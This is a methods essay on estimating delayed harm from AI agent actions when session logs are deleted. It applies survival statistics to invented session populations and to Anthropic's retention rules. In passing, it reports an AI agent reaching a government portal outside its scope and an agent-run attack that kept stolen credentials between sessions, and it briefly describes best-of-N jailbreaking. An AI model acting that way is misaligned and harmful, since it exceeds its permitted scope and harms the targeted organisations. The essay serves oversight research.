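# Designing AI log retention and follow-up so that delayed harm can be estimated without bias

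## Delayed harm, session logs and follow-up

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as editing code, sending messages, moving files and placing orders. Harm from these actions can appear at once or weeks or months later. To estimate how often delayed harm happens, a developer has to connect late outcomes with early actions through the logs of the agent's work. But developers delete logs after a time (the *retention period*), partly to protect users' privacy. If they keep the logs of dangerous-looking work longer than the rest, or undo the actions that looked dangerous, the remaining records give a distorted rate of harm. The remedies are choices about which logs to keep, how long to keep them, and which outcomes to keep monitoring. Most of these remedies come from survival statistics, which deals with the time until an event. Nobody appears to have published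 an application of the whole set to deployed AI agents.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a file-upload page to a company's website. The agent writes the code, the tests pass and a colleague accepts the change, all within an hour. The code does not check what kind of file a visitor uploads. Four months later, an attacker notices this, uploads a script and uses it to copy the customer database.

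A *session* is the agent's whole run, from the request to its last step, and it is the unit to follow. Writing the upload code into the repository is an *action*. The clock starts at the action (*time zero*), no matter when somebody finds the flaw, so the theft falls on about day 120. The theft is a *delayed harm* because an action in the session caused it and it appeared only after the session had ended. *Follow-up* is the time during which someone could still notice a harm and trace it to its session. A *flag* is a mark that a classifier, reviewer or user report puts on a session because it looks risky. The upload session would probably have had none, since the code looked ordinary. A session with dozens of actions needs a rule for choosing time zero, though the choice should seldom matter much when sessions last hours and harms take months.

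*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) works from the OECD's definition of harm, which covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

### Two records and the link between them

Estimating delayed harm requires a session log and a record of the outcome. The session log contains the request, the files and pages the agent read, and each tool call with its result. These roughly cover the inputs, execution and outputs that log analysis tracks, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe it in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Ezell and colleagues add the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which public incident databases usually lack because it may be sensitive. They recommend that developers retain such material for investigators.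 The outcome record might be a breach notice, an entry in a vulnerability database or a customer's complaint. Other people usually hold this record, and it may arrive at any time after the session.

If the developer deletes the upload session's log on day 30, the theft still happens on day 120, and newspapers may report it. But nobody can then tell which session it came from, or perhaps even that an agent wrote the code. For the estimate, follow-up of that session therefore ended on day 30.

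Delayed harm is easier to trace in software because public repositories keep their own history. Vibe Security Radar, a project that looks for AI-written security flaws, starts from published vulnerabilities, traces each fix back to the change that introduced the flaw, and checks that change for the signature of an AI tool. This can identify the tool, but the prompt and the agent's reasoning are only in the developer's log, if it still exists. An agent that sends e-mails or buys things leaves no public history. Gaps in a history can also produce wrong results. In the data behind *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), 15–46% of the later changes were missing, so the preceding change that a search found for a file was often the wrong one.

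Losing the logs of harmless sessions biases a harm rate as seriously as losing the logs of harmful ones. Bouke (2026) reviewed 22 public incident reports in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* and found that they give neither the number of out-of-scope attempts before the successful one nor the number that the environment blocked. Such reports supply only the numerator of a rate, because the denominator requires sessions in which nothing went wrong, and developers have the least reason to keep those logs.

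In one of Bouke's cases, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The developer detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and disclosed it on 24 September, 98 days after the event. Only the discovery was late in this case, but late discovery affects tracing in the same way as delayed harm. Logs kept for 30 days would have expired before anyone knew to look for them.

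### Censoring, the hazard and the harm curve

Follow-up of a session ends when harm appears, or before then if the log expires or the study closes. Statisticians call the second case *censoring*. If a session's log expires on day 30 without harm, the developer knows only that the time to harm, if harm ever comes, is longer than 30 days.

Leaving such cases out is a mistake. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines how long exclusions, the exceptions that security teams write into detection rules to silence false alarms, stay in place. Of 1,584 exclusions, 203 were removed and 1,381 were still in place when the data ended. An average over the 203 finished durations would ignore the only thing known about the other 1,381, that each had lasted at least as long as it was observed.

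A simple fix is to count only cases that have been followed for the full window. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines whether attackers exploited a vulnerability within 60 or 90 days of its publication, and includes only vulnerabilities that had been public for the whole window by 28 October 2026. Without that restriction, the newest vulnerabilities would look safer because attackers had had less time to exploit them. This fix doesn't work when session logs expire before the window ends. If every log expires on day 30 and the study measures harm within 180 days, there are no sessions to count because none can be followed for the full window.

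Analysts can use partial windows by estimating the *hazard*, the chance that harm appears on a given day among sessions still under observation and so far free of harm. A session that drops out on day 30 contributes to the hazard for only those thirty days. Multiplying the daily chances of staying harm-free gives the share of sessions without harm by any date. Subtracting that share from one gives the *harm curve*, the estimated share of sessions that have caused harm by each day after the action.

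Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the hazard across a mixture of tasks can appear to fall even when each task's hazard is constant, because the riskiest tasks fail early and leave the safer ones behind. Zhao measures time by how long a human would need for the task, while here it is measured in days since an action, but the same arithmetic applies. A harm curve that flattens after two months therefore does not show that any particular flaw has become less dangerous with age.

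### The Kaplan-Meier estimator on ten sessions

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard estimator in 1958. On each day on which harm appears, take the share of sessions under observation that stayed harm-free, and multiply these shares together:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ are the days with harm, $d_i$ is the number of sessions that cause harm on day $t_i$, $n_i$ is the number under observation and harm-free just before day $t_i$, and $S(t)$ is the share still harm-free at day $t$. The harm curve is $1 - S(t)$. The ten sessions below are invented and have far more harm than any real product would show.

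| Session | Follow-up ended | Reason | Under observation just before | Share staying harm-free | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | day 10 | harm | 10 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| B, C, D | day 30 | logs deleted | 9 | no harm | 0.900 |
| E | day 45 | harm | 6 | 5/6 | 0.750 |
| F | day 90 | log deleted | 5 | no harm | 0.750 |
| G | day 120 | harm | 4 | 3/4 | 0.5625 |
| H, I, J | day 180 | study closed | 3 | no harm | 0.5625 |

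By day 180 the estimated share with harm is 1 − 0.5625, or about 44%. Dividing the three harms by all ten sessions gives 30%, which treats the four sessions with deleted logs as harmless for the full 180 days. Dropping those four gives three out of six, or 50%. That is too high because a harmful session is counted as soon as the harm occurs, while a harmless one is counted only if its log is kept until day 180.

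Weighting the sessions gives the same result. Each session starts with a weight of 0.10. When B, C and D drop out on day 30, their weight is split equally among the six sessions still under observation, which brings each to 0.15. E's harm therefore adds 0.15 to the curve instead of 0.10. F's weight is likewise split among the last four sessions, so G's harm adds 0.1875. Together with A's 0.10, the total is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, or about 44%.

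The estimate therefore uses the sessions still being followed to represent those that have dropped out. This is valid only if dropping out is unrelated to later risk, which statisticians call *non-informative censoring*. If the developer deleted B, C and D because they looked safe, the six sessions that remained were riskier as a group, and 44% is too high for all ten.

Ten sessions also give a very imprecise estimate. Greenwood's formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses to calculate intervals for agent runs, gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 83% here. When harm is rare, the median time to harm is also undefined, because the curve never gets near one half. *The Exclusion Ratchet* has the same problem and reads its curve at fixed horizons instead. This is sensible for delayed harm too, for example by estimating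 harm by day 30 and by day 180.

### Time-to-event studies of AI agents

Researchers already apply these methods to agents, mostly to events other than harm. The closest analogue, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), followed 648,959 lines of code that coding agents and humans had added to 215 open-source projects. Time zero was when a project accepted the change, the event was the first later edit to the line, and lines still untouched on 31 December 2025 were censored. Among edited lines, the median delay was 40 days, so a 30-day window would have missed more than half of the edits. An edit does not necessarily indicate harm, since it may only add a feature. The study also lost some records before it began because one project was no longer public, another had rewritten its history, and the researchers could not locate the point of acceptance for 359 changes.

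*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same three authors, varied nine measurement choices on this code. For the autonomous agent Devin, the result depended on those choices. When the paper treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was edited sooner than human code. When it accounted for lines in one project tending to change together, 3 did. Outcomes of sessions from one customer or one codebase are probably correlated in a similar way, and an analysis that ignores this will make its results look more certain than they are.

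*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs across eight model families in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. About one run in six ended in an early claim. The hazard was highest at the first step, when 6.2% of runs ended in a claim, and was low for most of the run after that. Every other valid run stopped at step 20 by design, whatever the agent had been doing, so the censoring does not bias the hazard estimate. However, an early claim happens within the run, unlike delayed harm, and the paper says the task is not a proxy for deployment.

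*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how ignoring censoring biases an estimate. It studies agents that store a worked-out answer and reuse it. When the underlying facts change, the stored memory goes stale and gives wrong answers until some rule retires it, a delay the paper measures in uses. Two vote-counting rules, modelled on the published systems ExpeL and ACE, produced 1,954 and 1,865 stale episodes, of which 1,241 and 999 were still open when the data ended. Counting each open episode at its length so far gave mean delays of 363 and 366 uses. The Kaplan-Meier curves gave means of 3,014 and 2,569 within the first 10,000 uses, seven to eight times longer. The medians on those curves were only 375 and 211, so nearly all of the correction comes from the long tail of slow cases, and delayed harm has a similar tail.

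Nobody could repeat this exercise for most agent evaluations. Bouke treats each attempt by an agent as ending in approved completion, a safe stop, an escape from its permitted scope, or continuation, and asks what an evaluation must record to estimate the hazard of each. He says evaluations "seldom record the per-attempt, per-outcome data the estimator consumes". Of 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026, 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure, in effect recording censored runs as events. Only 26 released any step-by-step records, and none met every condition. The designers of these controlled tests could have saved everything, whereas developers of deployed agents also have privacy promises to keep.

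### An invented population of 100,000 sessions

The comparisons below use one made-up example. A developer runs 100,000 agent sessions and flags 5,000. Nobody *reverts* an agent's action, meaning nobody undoes it or blocks it before it takes effect. Within 180 days, 10% of the flagged sessions and 0.2% of the unflagged ones cause harm. In both groups, 40% of the harms appear by day 30 and the rest appear later.

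| Invented example | Sessions | Harms by day 30 | Harms on days 31–180 | Harms by day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 200 | 300 | 500 (10%) |
| Unflagged | 95,000 | 76 | 114 | 190 (0.2%) |
| All | 100,000 | 276 | 414 | 690 (0.69%) |

The true harm curve therefore reaches 0.276% on day 30 and 0.69% on day 180. The flagged 5% of sessions account for 72% of the harms, and the other 190 harms come from unflagged sessions. Harms fall from about nine a day in the first month to fewer than three a day afterwards, but most still occur after day 30. If harms strike sessions independently, chance alone would move the total of 690 by about 50 in either direction. An estimate well outside 640 to 740 has some other cause, such as the rule that determined which records were kept.

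## What makes the end of follow-up non-informative

To state exactly when censoring is non-informative, let $T$ be the day on which a session's harm appears and $C$ the day on which its follow-up would end for another reason, such as deletion of the log. On every day $t$, this has to hold:

$$P(T=t \mid T\ge t,\ C\ge t) \;=\; P(T=t \mid T\ge t)$$

The left side is the hazard among sessions still under follow-up. The right side is the hazard among all sessions still harm-free, including those that nobody can trace any more. Overgaard and Hansen (2019) proved in *On the assumption of independent right censoring* that the Kaplan-Meier estimator approaches the true harm curve as the number of sessions grows if and only if the two sides are equal on every day that follow-up reaches.

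They also give an equivalent form that is easier to check against a deletion rule. Among sessions that cause harm on day 120, the share with surviving logs on that day must equal the share among all sessions that were harm-free until then. If logs survive for 80% of the harmful sessions but only 50% of the whole group, the estimated hazard for day 120 is 1.6 times the true one.

A slightly stronger condition is that the sessions that drop out on any day would have gone on to cause harm at the same rate as those that stay. This guarantees the equation above, but the equation can also hold without it if differences between the sessions cancel. Overgaard and Hansen show that forecasting harm for the sessions still on file requires the stronger condition. Designers should aim for it even without such forecasts, because they can't plan for the differences to cancel.

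The condition often fails for all sessions together and still holds within groups. Let $X$ stand for what the developer recorded about a session, such as its length, the model version and the type of customer. The weaker version is:

$$P(T=t \mid T\ge t,\ C\ge t,\ X) \;=\; P(T=t \mid T\ge t,\ X)$$

The developer can then estimate a harm curve for each group and average the curves, using each group's share of the original sessions.

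The names for these conditions vary. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues, 2020) uses "independent censoring" for the overall version. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the within-group version and calls the overall version "random". Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers and found that about 72% used performance measures that did not suit their aims, often without stating their assumptions about censoring.

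### Three problems that resemble censoring

A censored session enters the records with a known start and later drops out. If a contract forbids logging for some customers, their sessions never enter the records, and the harm curve describes only the other customers. Late entry causes a related error. Suppose a developer restores old logs from a backup, but only for customers still active on day 60. These logs cannot include a harm on day 20 that drove a customer away. Andersen and colleagues advise counting late entrants as under observation only from the day they enter. Otherwise, the first 60 days in this example would look safer than they were.

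Harms can also go unnoticed while the log is intact. If reviewers check flagged sessions every week but unflagged ones only after a complaint, they will miss more harms in the unflagged group. The estimator then counts each session with a missed harm as harm-free, and correcting for deleted logs does not fix this error. In medicine, Andersen and colleagues describe the same problem with dementia, which doctors diagnose earlier in patients who visit more often.

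Finally, a *competing event* may make the harm impossible. If the customer from the earlier example takes the upload page offline on day 60, no attacker can use it on day 120. If the analyst treats this as censoring, the harm curve shows what would happen if no page ever went offline. To estimate how many sessions actually lead to harm, the analyst can use the Aalen-Johansen estimator, an extension of Kaplan-Meier that keeps this session in the denominator but treats it as unable to cause harm. Reverting an agent's action also changes what harm can follow, so the treatment of reverted sessions depends on whether the developer wants the harm rate with reversions or without them.

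### Four ways to lose a log

*On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (Wen, Sarvet and Young, 2025) gives two reasons the condition can fail. Either something unrecorded influences both the end of follow-up and the outcome, or the event that ends follow-up itself changes the outcome. It is useful to check a deletion rule for both problems.

If a timer deletes every log 90 days after the action, deletion is unrelated to risk, and the harm curve is sound up to day 90 but can't be extended to later days from these logs. A fixed calendar date is less safe. Suppose a study closes on 31 December and the agent became safer during the year. The newest sessions then have both the lowest risk and the shortest follow-up, so the overall condition fails. Andersen and colleagues describe this problem for patients whose prognosis improves over the years, and they address it by grouping cases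 by the period in which they started.

A user can end follow-up by deleting a session, and the developer usually doesn't know why. The reason is plainly related to harm if the user wanted to remove an embarrassing mistake by the agent, and it may be related if the work was confidential. A user who closes the whole account may also stop maintaining the code that the agent wrote, in which case leaving directly raises the risk of harm.

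Suppose a script frees storage by deleting long sessions first. Long sessions contain more actions and so probably cause more harm, which would make the remaining sessions safer as a group than the full set. But if the script selects only by length, the end of follow-up is still non-informative among sessions of equal length, provided some of the long ones are kept.

Deleting a session's log when a reviewer finds nothing wrong makes the estimate too high if the reviewer has any skill, as with sessions B, C and D. Recording the verdict does not help, because every session with the verdict "nothing wrong" loses its log and none is left to represent the others.

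Whether the estimate of harm is too low or too high therefore depends on whether riskier or safer logs are deleted sooner. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated the size of the error for five equal groups with different risks, when roughly two thirds of individuals were censored. When true survival was 20%, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 31% if the riskiest groups dropped out fastest and 9% if the safest did. They found noticeable errors only when censoring was both heavy and strongly linked to risk. Both conditions can easily hold for AI logs, because developers delete most of them and often choose which to keep based on how dangerous they look.

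Andersen and colleagues recommend recording why each subject's follow-up ended. This takes almost no extra work for logs, because the deletion job can write a reason code, such as "timer" or "user request", in a small record that remains after the log is deleted.

### Why follow-up data cannot settle the question

We cannot test the condition on the data themselves, and the table shows why. World A is the invented population of 100,000 sessions, in which a process unrelated to risk deletes half of the remaining logs on day 30. In World B, also invented, the deleted sessions were more dangerous.

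| Invented example | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms by day 30 | 276 | 276 |
| Harm-free logs deleted on day 30 | 49,862 | 49,862 |
| Harms on days 31–180, log kept | 207 | 207 |
| Harms on days 31–180, log deleted | 207 | 1,000 |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate for day 180 | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| True share with harm by day 180 | 0.69% | 1.48% |

The developer sees every row except the fourth and the last, and the visible rows are identical in both worlds. More sessions would not help the developer tell the worlds apart, because the visible rows would still match if both worlds were a hundred times larger.

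Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this is always so. He wrote about animals exposed to several causes of death, where death from one cause hides when another would have killed the animal. Log deletion hides the time of harm in the same way. Let $Q_j(t)$ be the probability of surviving to age $t$ and later dying of cause $j$, which an experiment can measure. Tsiatis gave each cause the rate

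$$r_j(t) = \frac{-Q_j'(t)}{\sum_i Q_i(t)}$$

which is simply the observed rate of deaths from that cause among the animals still alive. He then showed that independent causes with these rates reproduce the measured $Q_j$ exactly. Any set of follow-up times and reasons therefore fits a model with non-informative censoring, whatever process produced it. A good fit is no evidence for the model, and Tsiatis warned against researchers' habit of taking it as such.

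His numerical example has two strongly linked causes. If only the first cause existed, a share $e^{-0.1t}$ of the animals would survive to age $t$. The usual calculation, which assumes the causes are independent, gives $e^{-0.1t-0.05t^2}$. At age 4 the true share is 67%, but the calculated share is 30%.

An HIV treatment programme in Kenya had the same problem with real patients. Of 8,977 adults, 3,624 stopped coming to the clinics, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of mortality was 1.7%. Outreach workers searched for 1,143 of the missing patients and learned what had happened to 621, of whom 124 had died. With these deaths included, Egger, Spycher and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, estimated mortality at 9.5%. No one could have discovered this from the clinics' own follow-up times, so outreach workers had to visit people's homes.

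Recorded variables help a little. If the records show that long sessions lose their logs sooner and also cause more harm, they contradict the overall condition, as Slud and Rubinstein point out. But we then have to ask whether the condition holds among the long sessions. Some statisticians add assumptions to learn more from the data. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded variables, combined with an assumed form of model, overturn Tsiatis's result. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) assumes that each of two recorded variables affects only one of the two times, and that the link between the times has a particular mathematical form. For example, a storage shortage in one data centre might affect when logs are deleted but not when harm occurs. The data can refute these assumptions jointly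 but cannot prove them. By contrast, *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) holds that restrictions which make the results more informative are untestable.

Evidence for the condition therefore has to come from outside the follow-up data. A developer can get this evidence more easily than a hospital, because the developer writes the deletion rule, whereas doctors often have to guess why a patient dropped out. If the rule depends only on the time since the action, it cannot single out dangerous sessions. The condition then holds by design, as long as nothing else removes logs.

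*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) makes the end of follow-up non-informative by design. It measures how many responses a language model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. Testing every prompt until that happens would take too many responses, so the method limits the number sampled for each prompt. For a given prompt, the limit is independent of when the unsafe response would come, so the censoring is non-informative even though it is heavy. Where the design cannot control which cases drop out, it can still provide for tracing some of them. Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) propose this in *Double sampling for informatively missing data* as an alternative to correcting for the missing data afterwards.

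### Weighting the remaining sessions

When the logs are already gone, the usual correction is *inverse probability of censoring weighting*. James Robins introduced the weighted Kaplan-Meier estimator in 1993. Robins and Finkelstein (2000), in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, applied it to a trial in which many patients stopped or switched treatment. They counted each of these patients as censored from that point and used measurements taken during the trial to adjust for differences between these patients and the rest.

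Let $G(t \mid X)$ be the probability that a session with recorded features $X$ is still under follow-up on day $t$. A harm that appears when this probability is one quarter counts four times, because about three similar harms went unseen. The estimated harm curve for $N$ sessions is

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\ \text{harm seen by } t} \frac{1}{\hat G(T_i \mid X_i)}$$

To estimate $G$, the analyst divides follow-up into short intervals and fits a model, often a logistic regression, for the chance of dropping out in each. Multiplying a session's chances of staying across intervals gives $\hat G$, and the session's weight is $1/\hat G$. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes these steps and recommends a "stabilised" weight, which replaces the 1 in the numerator with another probability of staying to improve precision.

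Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 invented sessions are long, and that these cause 500 of the 690 harms, again 40% of them by day 30. On day 30 the cost-saving script deletes a random 75% of the long logs. The developer then sees only 75 of the 300 later harms from long sessions, but all 114 later harms from short ones. Unweighted Kaplan-Meier gives 0.50%. Because only one in four long logs remains, each later harm from a long session should get a weight of 4. Adding the 276 harms seen by day 30 gives 276 + 4 × 75 + 114 = 690, and the correct estimate of 0.69%.

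Weighting works only if the recorded features explain every link between deletion and risk. If the script's operator also spared some logs that looked suspicious, and did not record this, the weights are wrong. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* notes that a badly specified model, for example one that omits an interaction between two features, can also make them wrong. The developer must also keep the features after deleting the logs. A developer who deletes a session's length along with its log can no longer tell how many long sessions are missing.

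The other requirement is *positivity*, which means that every kind of session must have a chance above zero of staying under follow-up to the end. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) writes it as $G(t \mid X) \ge \varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, at every time up to the horizon. If the script deletes every long log, $G$ is zero for long sessions after day 30, so the weight is one divided by zero, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. A chance close to zero is also a problem. If only 20 of the 19,800 harm-free long logs were left, the developer would usually see no later harm from them, and a single case would count as 990.

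### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing sessions

Worst-case bounds avoid both requirements. The lower bound supposes that no session with a deleted log caused harm later, and the upper bound that all of them did. With $D(t)$ harms seen by day $t$ and $L(t)$ sessions lost before then without harm,

$$\frac{D(t)}{N} \;\le\; F(t) \;\le\; \frac{D(t)+L(t)}{N}$$

For the ten sessions in the earlier table, three harms and four deleted logs give a range from 30% to 70%. The range always contains the true share for the recorded sessions, as long as the developer notices every harm that happens during follow-up and knows how many logs it deleted.

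The width of the bounds equals the share of sessions lost, so when harm is rare, even modest losses make the bounds too wide to be useful. If a process unrelated to risk deletes 10% of the invented population's logs on day 30, the bounds for day 180 are 0.65% and 10.6%, while the true value is 0.69%. If every log expires on day 30, the upper bound is 100%.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. In *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis*, Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2025) assume a limit on how long patients can survive after leaving a trial, which is realistic for some lung cancers because few patients live more than a few months. A developer might similarly assume that at most 5% of the deleted sessions would have caused harm later. This assumption would need to be justified, but in the 10% example it lowers the upper bound to about 1.15%.

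Bounds are most useful when few records are missing. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) uses them to compare prediction models on three data sets. The bounds confirmed the ranking produced by weighting for mortgage prepayments, where there was little censoring. For the other two data sets, the data alone did not support the ranking.

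### Varying the assumed link to risk

Sensitivity analysis lies between a single estimate and the worst case. Slud and Rubinstein use a number $\rho$, the hazard among sessions that have dropped out divided by the hazard among those still under follow-up. For a constant $\rho$, their estimate of the harm-free share is

$$\hat S_\rho(t) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\,n(t) + \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} c_k \prod_{i=k+1}^{d} \frac{n_i-1}{n_i+\rho-1}\right]$$

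$n(t)$ is the number of sessions still under follow-up and harm-free after day $t$, $d$ is the number of harms by day $t$, $n_i$ is the number of sessions under observation just before the $i$-th harm, and $c_k$ is the number that dropped out between harm $k$ and the next one. The product is the estimated chance that a session stayed harm-free after dropping out. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate, and setting $\rho$ to zero or infinity gives the worst-case bounds.

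| Assumed $\rho$, ten invented sessions | Estimated harm by day 180 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| ½ | 38% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 51% |
| infinity | 70% |

Slud and Rubinstein applied the method to 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating heart attacks as the event and strokes or embolisms as censoring. At 51 months the worst-case bounds on survival were 17% and 43%. Restricting $\rho$ to values between ½ and 2 narrowed the bounds to 26% and 36%, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 31%.

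The Kenyan study varied its assumption more simply. About 20% of the patients whom outreach workers traced had died, but those they could not find may have fared worse. Assuming 25% or 30% for all missing patients raised the programme's estimated mortality from 9.5% to 11.4% or 13.5%. *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) combines the methods by first adjusting for the measured factors and then varying only the remaining link between censoring and failure time.

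The weak point is the choice of range, because the data cannot show which values of $\rho$ are plausible. In the invented population with 10% of logs lost, varying $\rho$ from ½ to 2 moves the estimate only from 0.67% to 0.73%. If deletion depends on the flag, however, the true $\rho$ can lie far outside a range that would seem generous in a medical study, because flagged sessions in that population are about 50 times as likely to cause harm as unflagged ones.

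## Retention that depends on flags, reports and customer choice

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deletion depends on whether the data was flagged. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the rules for consumer accounts, including coding sessions run from those accounts. The table lists these rules as of July 2026 and the effect each would have on an estimate of delayed harm.

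| What happens to the session | How long Anthropic keeps the log | Effect on a harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves it alone | No fixed period | None while the log exists |
| The user deletes it | Up to 30 days after the deletion | Informative censoring if the user's reason has to do with harm |
| Automated systems flag it as a policy violation | Up to 2 years (classifier scores up to 7 years) | Informative censoring, because flagged logs can outlast the others |
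| The user sends feedback or a bug report | 5 years | Informative censoring if problems prompt the feedback |
| The user allows training on it | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Exclusion, if nobody can link a later harm to the log |

The 30 days in the second row start when the user deletes the chat, so they are not a general limit. Anthropic does have a general 30-day limit for businesses that use its most capable models, which it calls covered models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has kept these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform since 9 June 2026. It then deletes them automatically unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's list of covered models describes the 30 days as a minimum and exempts logs under a safety investigation. A later version of the list applies the same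 standard policies to Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic keeps some data because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. On 2 April, Anthropic announced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* updates (2026) that it had finished an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

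The deletion is meant to protect privacy. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A few approved reviewers can, and a tamper-proof log records each time they open one.

Both reasons make sense, but together they lead to a rule that keeps suspicious sessions and deletes ordinary ones, and estimating delayed harm requires both kinds.

### The estimate under a 30-day and two-year rule

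Suppose the developer in the example with 100,000 invented sessions deletes unflagged logs after 30 days and flagged logs after two years. This combines the 30-day rule for covered models with the two-year limit for flagged consumer chats. Any limit over 180 days for flagged logs would give the same results.

Up to day 30 nothing is wrong. The developer can trace all 276 early harms, and every session is still under observation. On day 30 the developer deletes the logs of the 94,924 unflagged sessions that have caused no harm so far, which leaves 4,800 flagged sessions. Of these, 300 cause harm by day 180. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is

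$$1-\left(1-\frac{276}{100{,}000}\right)\left(1-\frac{300}{4{,}800}\right)=1-0.99724\times 0.9375\approx 6.5\%$$

The true share is 0.69%, so the estimate is more than nine times too high. Each remaining flagged session represents about 21 sessions, including itself, so the 300 later harms count as about 6,200, when there were actually 414. Because the sample is large, Greenwood's formula gives a 95% interval of 5.8% to 7.2%, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

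A simpler method is to divide the number of harms that the developer can trace by the number of all sessions. The developer can trace 276 + 300 = 576 harms, which gives a rate of 0.576% but misses the 114 later harms from unflagged sessions. This estimate is fairly close only because the classifier in the example is good. The table compares that classifier with another invented one that also flags 5,000 sessions but catches only 100 of the 690 harmful ones. The timing of the harms is the same in both cases.

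| Invented example, harm by day 180 | Flags catch 500 of 690 | Flags catch 100 of 690 |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Traced harms divided by all sessions | 0.576% | 0.336% |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.576% to 95.5% | 0.336% to 95.1% |

If the developer replaced the weak classifier with the good one, the Kaplan-Meier estimate would more than quadruple even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed. Someone comparing estimated harm rates before and after the upgrade could easily conclude that a new model was more dangerous.

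The worst-case bounds contain the truth but are useless for any decision. A sensitivity analysis that varies $\rho$ from ½ to 2 does worse. The true $\rho$ is about 1/50, so the range this analysis gives with the good classifier, about 3.6% to 12%, excludes the truth.

### Why separate curves for flagged and unflagged sessions don't help

The developer knows which sessions it flagged, so the obvious repair is to estimate a curve for each group and average the two. For the flagged group this works, and the curve reaches the correct 10% by day 180. For the unflagged group the curve reaches 76 harms in 95,000 sessions, or 0.08%, on day 30 and then stops, because nobody follows any unflagged session beyond that day. Writing $F_u(180)$ for the unknown share of unflagged sessions with harm by day 180, the average is

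$$F(180)=0.05\times 10\%+0.95\times F_u(180)$$

The records show only that $F_u(180)$ lies between 0.08% and 100%. Substituting these values gives 0.576% and 95.5%, the same worst-case bounds as before. Weighting also fails, because positivity does not hold for unflagged sessions after day 30. Some software carries the last value of a curve forward, which makes the lower bound look like a finished estimate.

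An analyst might instead assume that harms in unflagged sessions follow the same timing as those in the flagged group, where 40% appeared by day 30. The 76 early harms in unflagged sessions would then imply 190 by day 180, giving the correct total of 690. This works only because the example gives both groups the same timing. If just 10% of the unflagged group's harms appeared by day 30, the same 76 early harms would imply 760 by day 180, and the true share for all sessions would be 1.26%.

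It is quite plausible that harm appears more slowly in unflagged sessions, because a classifier is more likely to flag an agent deleting a database than a slow-acting flaw such as the missing file-type check. Under this retention rule, the developer's records would look the same whether or not this is true, so the developer would have to guess about timing to choose between 0.69% and 1.26%.

### Feedback, training consent and classifier scores

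Feedback extends retention to five years, so some unflagged sessions have long follow-up. These sessions may not represent the rest, because users don't send bug reports at random. Suppose that 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged sessions lead to an early bug report and that 1% of these cause harm by day 180, compared with 0.2% of unflagged sessions in general. About six of the 1,000 would cause harm after day 30. If an analyst uses these 1,000 sessions to represent all unflagged ones, the overall estimate is 1.15%, which is two thirds too high, and most of the excess comes from those six cases. A thumbs-up also counts as feedback, and satisfied users may have had safer sessions, so with real feedback the estimate could be too high or too low.

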